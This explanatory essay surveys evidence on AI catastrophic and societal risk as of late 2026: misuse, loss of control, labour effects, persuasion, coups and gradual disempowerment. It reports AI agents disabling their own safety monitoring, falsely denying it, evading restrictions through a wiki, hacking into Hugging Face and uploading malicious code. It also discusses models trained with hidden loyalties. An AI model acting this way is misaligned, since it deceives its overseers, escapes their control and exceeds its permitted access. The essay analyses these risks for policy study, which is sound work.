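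The trial is good evidence that chatbots did not give amateurs the skills of virologists in the summer of 2025. It can't rule out a modest effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints an October 2026 reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic as vigilant, although strict biological filters also drive away customers. The ability premise is plausible for biology but much less well supported than for hacking.

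### Whether developers can prevent harm

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later it described two more, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Kapoor and Narayanan mention other incidents that had surfaced by September. In one, OpenAI agents used an old wiki to communicate with one another despite restrictions. In another, agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code.

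These cases show that such behaviour has happened more than once. They are not enough to estimate how often it happens, because they include only the incidents OpenAI noticed and chose to publish, and calculating a rate would also require the total number of times its agents ran.

Safeguards against misuse have also failed. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. These classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, were among the most important safeguards against people using the model to help them make such weapons.

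The blog post takes its title from Anthropic's own 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would cause little harm, that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unknown misalignment throughout its behaviour, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage if Anthropic were wrong. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from an earlier set of models "very low, but not fully negligible".

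METR published a review of the misalignment argument on October 20. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

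METR, an outside evaluator with little reason to flatter the company, did not think its models were about to cause a catastrophe. But that assurance was based on the models' limited ability, so it lasts only as long as those limits do, and METR measures ability as growing tenfold a year. METR found the other layers weak, though they are meant to hold when a model becomes more capable. In May, METR (2026) had similarly agreed that the risk from models automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

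Many security specialists reject the language of rogue AI. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) argue that poor security caused the summer's hacking incidents, and that talk of runaway models shifts responsibility from companies to their products. Anthropic once made a similar argument about its own models. According to Mowshowitz, it told Congress in a letter that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked the letter back.

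The objection is a good one about blame, but it does much less to refute the premise, because systems can still escape if rich and expert companies omit basic precautions. It does weaken the claim that developers "cannot" prevent loss of control, since the incidents show only that they did not. Kapoor and Narayanan think that known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face breach, though they add that controlling more capable agents is not a solved problem. Law can correct carelessness more easily than a lack of known methods, since a court or regulator can order a company to use a known method but can't order it to discover a new one.

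It is also unsettled what developers would have to achieve. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on loss of control rarely establish what control is or what exactly people would lose. The Hugging Face agents were out of OpenAI's control for days before Hugging Face stopped them. A catastrophe would require a loss of control that lasts longer or does its damage sooner. Progress is hard to measure as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss of control "nascent" and points out that a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it.

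### Competition between developers

The usual explanation for why companies would press on is that each fears losing to its rivals. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) says that competition rewards developers for putting speed ahead of thorough safety work. In 2026 the best-documented example is Anthropic, partly because it says more about safety than most of its rivals.

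Amodei has publicly called for slower development of frontier AI. Meanwhile, Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). The estimate is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

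Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, drew up a longer list, which Mowshowitz reproduces. It includes $500 billion in computing deals and a revised safety policy that drops earlier promises to slow or stop unilaterally if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business that predated the call for a slowdown, and that the policy needed flexibility. He also offered his own list of costly steps, such as supporting SB 53, delaying Mythos and blocking many biological queries.

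The best objection to the premise, which his reply contains, is that companies do sometimes give up money and speed for safety. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety. But Amodei also explained why Anthropic must stay at the frontier. It hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible development is possible, and he believes this works far better from the front. A company with that strategy can slow down a little, but it can't fall far behind, however sincere it is. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form than its advocates sometimes give it, in which developers still take danger into account but rivalry limits how long any one of them will wait to resolve a safety concern.

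### Harm that nobody can repair

Most damage from technology can be repaired at some expense. Companies restored their computers after NotPetya, and Hugging Face replaced its credentials. But nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Scientists had Covid-19 vaccines ready for use within a year, which was extraordinarily fast, and millions of people still died. Publicly released model weights cannot be recalled either, although a copied model is dangerous only if somebody can use it to cause serious harm. Anthropic's risk report makes a similar distinction by assessing reversible and irreversible threats separately.

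The main objection is that smaller accidents will come first and give people time to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan call this the continuity hypothesis, and they think 2026 has supported it. The misbehaving agents were bad at hiding what they had done, the public learned of them long before they could do serious harm, and the reaction was fierce.

For loss of control, this is a strong reply to anyone who expects disaster without any warning. How reassuring it is depends on how quickly companies notice warning signs and disclose them. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May, but the company did not disclose this until the end of July. At METR's doubling rate, time horizons grow by almost half in two months. Companies may also fail to notice when their models cross the companies' own warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated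 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The continuity hypothesis is weaker for biological misuse, because failed attempts at a weapon usually happen in private and the first one the world hears about may be the one that works. The repair premise is therefore most convincing for engineered pandemics, where the evidence of AI's ability is thinner, and least convincing for ordinary cyberattacks, where that evidence is best. This mismatch is the biggest weakness in the argument as of late 2026.

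### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by Narayanan and Kapoor with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, sets out the main rival account. Their other examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so "normal" is not meant to be dismissive. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and argue that keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

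They distinguish a system's capability, which is what it could do if someone let it, from its power, which is what it can change in the world with the money, access and permissions people give it. A very capable program can't spend money without access to a bank account, for example. They then argue that people hand over power slowly, because someone has to turn a new method into a product, organisations have to rebuild their work around it, and in dangerous fields such as medicine they have to satisfy regulators first. Factories took decades to reorganise around the electric motor. This delay leaves time for ordinary safeguards, such as limited access rights, monitoring, audits and automatic cut-offs.

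They also doubt that developers can build safety into the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so it is often better to defend against misuse after the email is written, for instance with the recipient's email filter.

This account denies parts of all four premises. Its authors have also assessed some of their predictions. In their September 2026 essay, they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they neglected dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model. They also underestimated how fast abilities could grow in particular fields such as hacking. They still defend the continuity hypothesis and their advice to deal with specific risks one by one.

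So far, the claim about slow adoption has held up only in part. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, though in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used it. These figures don't refute the claim that deep change will be slow, because using a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a hospital around one. But an AI company can put a new model to work the day it finishes training, so slow adoption elsewhere gives no protection from what happens inside the company, which is where the 2026 incidents began.

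The distinction between capability and power remains useful, but it is less clear when AI systems can hack. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face by hacking, though OpenAI had not given it to them. Ordinary safeguards may well work when companies use them, but companies didn't always use them in the summer of 2026.

The essay *AI is not normal technology* criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning rather than their predictions. It objects that they infer from the gradual arrival of AI's effects that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The inference isn't valid as it stands, because something can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. Even so, their account has done better than a forecast of sudden, unannounced disaster would have, and they have publicly changed their minds where events contradicted them.

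### Experts' estimates of the probability

Several groups have asked experts to estimate the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, then the largest survey of its kind. In late 2023, it asked them for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was about 16%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

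When the researchers asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, the median doubled to 10%. This can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, which includes it. The respondents were apparently reacting to the vividness of the description as much as reporting a settled estimate.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) used a smaller sample and a more demanding method. Over several months in 2022, 169 people debated and revised their forecasts. They included subject specialists and "superforecasters" with strong records on ordinary geopolitical questions. The median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about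 2%. The debate did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

Both studies predate the models and incidents of 2026, so they don't measure how experts have reacted to them. They do show that serious concern is common among people who build AI, and that well-informed people's estimates for the same event can differ by a factor of eight. They can't show whose estimates are right, because there are no past AI extinctions to check them against. Machine learning researchers also aren't necessarily experts on pandemics or on how governments respond to emergencies.

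Some of the disagreement arises because moderate differences over each premise multiply into a large difference overall. A person who gives each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gives all four together a 41% chance. At 50% each, the result is about 6%. The overall figure alone doesn't show which premise people disagree about.

The questions in these surveys also concern extinction, permanent disempowerment or the death of hundreds of millions of people, all far above the threshold in SB 53. A respondent who put extinction at one in a thousand might consider a disaster just over that threshold quite likely, but no question covered disasters of that size.

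## How AI could destabilize societies

AI could weaken a society without killing anyone. Social stability is the ability of institutions to settle conflicts, keep essential services running and recover from shocks. In a stable society, for example, people obey court rulings against them, and banks reopen the morning after a computer failure.

A society can change a great deal and remain stable. Britain had three prime ministers in 2022, and its hospitals, courts and tax offices kept working. A secure government doesn't necessarily make a society stable. A government that jails its critics may last for decades, but it leaves people no peaceful way to decide who should replace it.

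Under this definition, if a million people lose their jobs, they suffer in any case, but the loss destabilizes a society only if unemployment benefits, new employers and elections cannot absorb it. Someone who claims that AI is destabilizing a country therefore has to show both that AI caused the harm and that institutions are coping less well as a result.

### Work, taxes and bargaining power

If AI becomes cheaper than employees for many tasks at once, faster than people can move into other work, those who lose their jobs will pay less tax just when more of them need public support. Workers who are still employed will find it harder to demand better pay because their employer could replace them with AI. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, describes the reverse situation in an essay quoted in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026): "Tighter job markets give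 workers options." Strikes by people whom software can replace will also win few concessions, so society will lose one of its peaceful ways of settling disputes over money.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out what happens to taxes. In their model, output is

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where K is capital (including AI), L is labour, A is productivity and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Workers receive the remaining share, 1 − α, so a tax on wages at rate τ collects τ(1 − α) of output. If workers receive 57% of income, a 30% tax collects about 17% of output. If their share falls to 20%, the same tax collects 6%. As α approaches 1, revenue from wages approaches zero as a share of output, whatever the rate. Korinek and Lockwood would shift taxes toward consumption. They present the loss of work as a scenario rather than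 a certainty, since people may go on paying for things made by humans.

*AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026), by ITIF, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of technology, calculates that labour's share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in one year before American tax revenue dropped at all. For revenue to stay below its starting level for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21%. Between the 1950s and 2023, it mostly stayed between 57% and 64%. The calculation counts against predictions of an imminent fiscal collapse, but it compares revenue only with its level in the first year. Pensions and health care usually cost more as an economy grows, so a government can run short of money even while its revenue is rising.

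Nothing on that scale has happened yet. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studied payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month and found no widespread job loss up to June 2026. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment had grown by about 6% overall, and by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations where a language model could affect the most tasks.

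Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

Forces other than AI could explain some of this. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims to show that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and then levelled off. The change closely followed interest rates, which the US central bank was raising to control inflation. Once the researchers accounted for those rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's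 release explained almost nothing more. In more than ten million LinkedIn profiles, they also found that graduates from 2021 onward were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap also opened before ChatGPT.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A graduate who has never been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so claims can stay flat while entry-level hiring falls. The claims data end in October 2025 and the LinkedIn job histories in December 2024, before agents could do much long, independent work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright rather than to help with them, which interest rates don't explain. But the gap shrinks when they account for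 the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms. They call their results descriptive rather than causal. Most plausibly, AI did not start the slump in entry-level hiring but has probably contributed to it since.

One study of graduates points in the same direction. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, scored each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates usually took before AI tools spread, then compared outcomes before and after late 2022. According to the Census Bureau's summary, initial employment among the most exposed graduates fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Students' later choices can't affect the scores, but the study can't fully separate the effect of AI from anything else that hit the same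 sectors at the same time. However, *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labour unions, concludes that exposure to AI does not appear to be driving young graduates' difficulties. It notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree was higher in 2017.

Studies also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted through hiring rather than base pay. By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The drop was largest among the lowest-paid workers. If they are right, AI is already reducing workers' bargaining power without putting them out of work, and employment figures don't capture the harm. But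 the two studies define exposure differently, and neither is strong enough to settle the question.

Irwin and Brown report a larger estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if pre-pandemic growth had continued. The researchers acknowledge that higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic may account for part of the gap. None of these studies shows that benefits, tax collection or wage bargaining have stopped working. So far, AI has at most made it harder to start a career in some fields, which is serious for those affected but far from destabilizing.

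### Shared infrastructure

Thousands of organisations rely on the same few operating systems, programming languages and cloud services, so one flaw can affect them all. AI adds to the danger by helping both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Once a flaw is public, everyone who uses the software must patch it before someone exploits it, and a rushed patch can itself shut a system down. A failure at one company then spreads to others that depend on its email or payment services.

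A run of failures in November 2026 looked like an example. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article, describe the sequence:

- On November 11, Microsoft's email and workplace software failed around the world. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
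- On November 13, a malfunction in the Federal Aviation Administration's network kept flights across the United States on the ground for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
- On November 16, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments.
- On November 17, Apple and Marriott had failures, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that carries classified messages.

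The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its failure. The companies gave few technical details, so outsiders can't rule out AI-written code or an AI tool as a factor in the other cases. But a cluster of failures in one week is weak evidence of a common cause, because large systems fail often and people notice a pattern only when several well-known companies have failures at about the same time.

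The NSA outage has the clearest connection to AI, though an indirect one. In October, AI helped find serious vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations rushed to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the patching had stopped some systems from restarting and that this had caused the outage. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance. If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by helping defenders find flaws, and leaving those flaws unpatched might have been worse.

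The affected services recovered within hours or days, so the episode is fairly reassuring by the definition of stability, but it also showed how little spare capacity some of those services have. A deliberate attack that hit payments, air traffic and government communications on the same day would be a much harder test, and AI's growing ability to hack makes such an attack easier to attempt.

### Persuasion, trust and elections

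Elections settle conflict only if voters can learn roughly what is true and the losing side accepts the result. AI could weaken both conditions. It could persuade people on a large scale, perhaps without their noticing, or fill public debate with so many convincing fakes that people stop believing even genuine recordings.

In controlled experiments, chatbots persuade people very well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation with an AI changed British adults' political views 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI was also more persuasive than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

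Chatbots can also move people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking with an AI for about seven minutes, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. Signing required entering their name and email address on a separate website. The effect on signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause, whereas changes of opinion came mostly from people who didn't. The persuasion methods that changed the most minds were also not the ones that produced the most signatures. A study that measures only opinions could therefore miss the effect of a campaign that gets existing supporters to act.

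All these participants were paid, and most people don't ordinarily ask a chatbot to change their politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to normal use. The researchers built their own chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks, during which their trust in it rose slightly. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.

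After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Even then, 40% never saw it. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

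A one-point shift could decide a close election, but the margin of error ran from 1.6 points against the intended direction to 3.7 points in its favor. The experiment is the best evidence so far against the fear that a company could secretly steer a whole electorate through casual conversation. But it covered only one fairly obscure policy, which the chatbot could raise at most once per relevant conversation. A company might have more success by slanting its chatbot's answers when users ask about candidates just before they vote. Campaigns can also start conversations themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and an AI could reply to everyone who answers.

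There is much less evidence on trust. These experiments measured opinions, signatures and donations. None tested whether AI makes voters on the losing side less willing to accept a result, a harm that could occur even if AI changed no votes.

### Seizing and keeping power

Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse to cooperate. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to follow orders, and a president who ignores an election needs officials, police and tax collectors to keep working. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

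Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025, in *AI-Enabled Coups*, that advanced AI could remove this check. They describe three ways in which a small group might use it:

- A head of state or a company's leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would then carry it into every government office or weapon that used the model.
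- A few people could keep the best systems for hacking, planning or weapons design to themselves, giving them an advantage nobody else could match.

The same systems could help a group keep power, because strikes and mass resignations matter less to a government that can run without the people who take part. Replacing officials with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost, could also weaken the check that strikes and resignations provide, even if nobody is plotting to keep power. This would be part of a slower process called gradual disempowerment.

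No coup of this kind is known to have taken place, so the argument relies on evidence about the parts of such a coup. Models can already hack well. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, a crude example of how a change inside one company can alter what millions of people read. Users noticed this change because it was so clumsy, but a hidden loyalty would have to survive much closer inspection.

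The need for physical force is a harder obstacle for plotters, because software can't occupy a parliament and armies still consist overwhelmingly of people. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between what an AI can do and what people allow it to do. That distinction applies here because a government would have to put AI in charge of its weapons and offices before anyone could use it to seize them. Plotters would also need agents that follow orders exactly, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers can't yet guarantee that.

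*Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that wider access to hacking models reduces the number of people needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. That seems right, but cutting off a capital's electricity doesn't make judges and army officers obey whoever did it, and access to the same models also helps defenders. The danger Davidson and colleagues describe is greatest if a government both hands much of its work to AI and lets one person control the systems. *The Last Vote* (Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) adds that governments could come to depend on a few private companies for public decisions, though it classifies risks and doesn't provide data on how often this happens. As of late 2026, the argument that AI could help someone seize power is coherent but has almost no direct evidence behind it. By the time such evidence appeared, it might be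 too late for courts or voters to act on it.

### China's rules on generative AI

China's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023, are an example of a law that protects stability without defining it. One clause of Article 4 forbids providers to generate content that undermines "social stability", incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. Providers that discover illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment.

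Some of these rules would be unremarkable elsewhere, such as those on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property, and many democracies also prohibit incitement to violence. But the measures place social stability beside the country's image and the survival of its political system, which encourages officials to treat all three as one interest. For example, an AI-generated rumour that a dam has burst could block the roads that rescuers need, but an accurate report that officials are hiding cracks in the dam might embarrass the government far more, even though it could save a town.

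Suppressing bad news can make a society less stable, because institutions need it to correct their mistakes. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for disturbing social order after he warned colleagues about a dangerous new illness, later named Covid-19. The reprimand protected officials from embarrassment for a few weeks and made it riskier for other doctors to speak up.

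### Protecting stability without protecting rulers

A law can avoid this problem by protecting particular functions, such as payments, emergency calls or vote counting, rather than public calm. It could require operators of essential services to test updates on a few machines first and to keep a backup that works without the main network. Officials can check whether an air traffic system has a backup, for example, without judging anyone's opinions.

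Legislators could regulate secrecy in AI persuasion rather than its content, for example by requiring companies to tell users when they have instructed a chatbot to promote a political view. This rule would prohibit the hidden advocacy that Velez and colleagues tested, but would still allow a citizen to ask a chatbot to write a furious attack on a minister. It would also have to bind governments and ruling parties, since they have the most to gain from a chatbot that quietly defends them.

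False statements are harder to regulate. A ban on telling voters the wrong polling date is fairly safe because a court can check the date, but a ban on "misleading" claims about the economy would let a government prosecute its opponents. An accurate report that a bank is insolvent can also start a run as quickly as a lie, so the law should never punish speech merely because it is destabilizing. It should also require proof that the statement was false and that the speaker knew it, and leave the decision to an independent court.

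## What it would mean for AI to threaten human values

A person's values are the things they care about enough to judge their own life and their institutions by, such as honesty, family, fairness or faith. People who say AI threatens human values may be making any of four claims, which call for different evidence and remedies.

An AI system may act against what people value. Suppose a nursing home tells a scheduling system to reduce falls, and the system keeps the residents in bed. Falls decrease, but the residents lose the daily walk that mattered more to them than the risk of a bruise. This is a failure of alignment, and the closest real cases are the 2026 incidents of escape and disabled monitoring.

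Using AI may also weaken people's ability to form values and act on them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother, sends the message it drafts, and handles her next dozen hard choices the same way. Even if the advice is good every time, after a few years she may struggle to say what she thinks about loyalty, or to decide anything important alone.

Institutions may stop serving human interests because they no longer depend on human work and consent. Governments pay for schools partly because the economy needs educated workers and ministers need parents' votes. A government that drew its revenue from data centres and kept order with machines could close the schools without losing anything it relied on.

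Finally, one set of values may become permanently fixed, which researchers call value lock-in. A ruling party might train the AI systems that run its courts, schools and police to uphold its doctrine, and to train their successors to do the same. Once the founders had died, even the party's own leaders would be unable to amend the doctrine.

Solving alignment would help the nursing home's residents but not the schoolchildren, because the machines in the school example do exactly what the government wants. Remedies can also conflict. A constitution that is very hard to amend protects people against institutions that drift away from them, but it brings a society closer to lock-in.

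### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without a coup or a rebellious machine. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought to function.
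3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system aggravates trouble in the others. A company that needs few workers can spend its wealth on changing the law, and the new law can make it richer.
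6. If the drift continues everywhere, people permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends most on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need them. This claim is hard to test because no society has run without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues use the analogy of rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them. Norway, which found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, is an obvious counterexample, but it already had strong institutions, and its government still needed Norwegians as teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors. The analogy provides some evidence that institutions serve people less when they need them less, but little evidence of how large this effect would be.

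The last step is weaker than the others. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need. Relative disempowerment need not lead to absolute disempowerment. If an economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of it fell from all to 5%, people would still have five times as much as before, but they would keep it only as long as whatever controlled the other 95% didn't take it.

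### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster. On its accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. She contrasts it with the decisive view, on which an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

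Kasirzadeh bases her account of the mechanism on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance spreads from one system to the next and grows through feedback. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a small shock can do enormous damage. She illustrates this with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged recordings have ruined public debate, and networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids.

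Institutions break down in this scenario, whereas in the one Kulveit and colleagues describe they may run more smoothly than ever, but for the benefit of someone or something else. A government that watched only for blackouts and bank runs could therefore miss gradual disempowerment.

Accumulative risk also connects the debates about social harms and existential risk, which people usually keep apart, because surveillance and manipulation could be early stages of an existential catastrophe as well as harms in themselves. But Kasirzadeh does not try to specify the thresholds for collapse, so her hypothesis can't be used to measure how close a society is to it. Many social harms also stop or reverse before they reach such a threshold.

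### Objections to the slow scenarios

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks history makes this implausible, because people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it, and sometimes change its course.

Some people already oppose AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. This opposition is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. But resistance works best while an institution still needs the people who resist, so its timing matters as much as its strength. Jedlička does not assume that resistance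 will be peaceful, and expects that merely anticipating very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

Another objection is that owners and voters would keep formal control, since shareholders could still dismiss an AI manager and parliament could still repeal any law. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can keep formal control without having real influence. Shareholders will rarely overrule a manager whose reasoning they cannot follow if they expect to lose money by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues also do not expect one institution to restrain the others reliably, because AI would be weakening people's influence over all of them at once.

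This reply is more convincing for companies, which competitors can ruin, than for governments, which can ban a practice nationwide. If a few owners keep real control, the result is a concentration of power among humans, which is bad for everyone else but is not the disempowerment of humanity.

AI can also strengthen human agency. A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer can use a chatbot to understand an eviction notice, and a blind person can use one to read a street sign. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued more broadly in an October lecture at Harvard that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment from today's systems than has occurred (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He also conceded that he could be wrong, and that many basic tenets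 of liberalism might have to go if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones.

Ball works for a company that sells AI, but his point about the labour market fits the employment data fairly well. It doesn't fully answer the argument, because individuals can gain abilities while citizens together lose influence. For example, AI lets anyone write a superb letter to a minister, but if ten million people do so and the minister's own AI answers them all, no human reads the letters.

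A more radical objection is that human disempowerment might not be bad. European aristocrats lost most of their power as their countries industrialised, though many continued to live well, and few people regret the change. But that power passed largely to other people, who had interests of their own and could eventually vote. The comparison works only if whatever gains power from humanity also has interests that matter morally, or at least looks after beings that do.

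### Handing over one decision after another

Imagine a small republic that hands a type of decision to an AI system only if trials show that the system decides better than people and a vote approves the change. It starts with driving, and road deaths fall by 90%. It then hands over medical diagnosis, followed by criminal sentencing and the national budget, and finally the choice of which decisions the system will take over next. Every vote passes easily and without threats from anyone.

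The vote on driving is hard to fault because people agree on what better driving is, anyone can count the deaths, and the republic can let people drive again.

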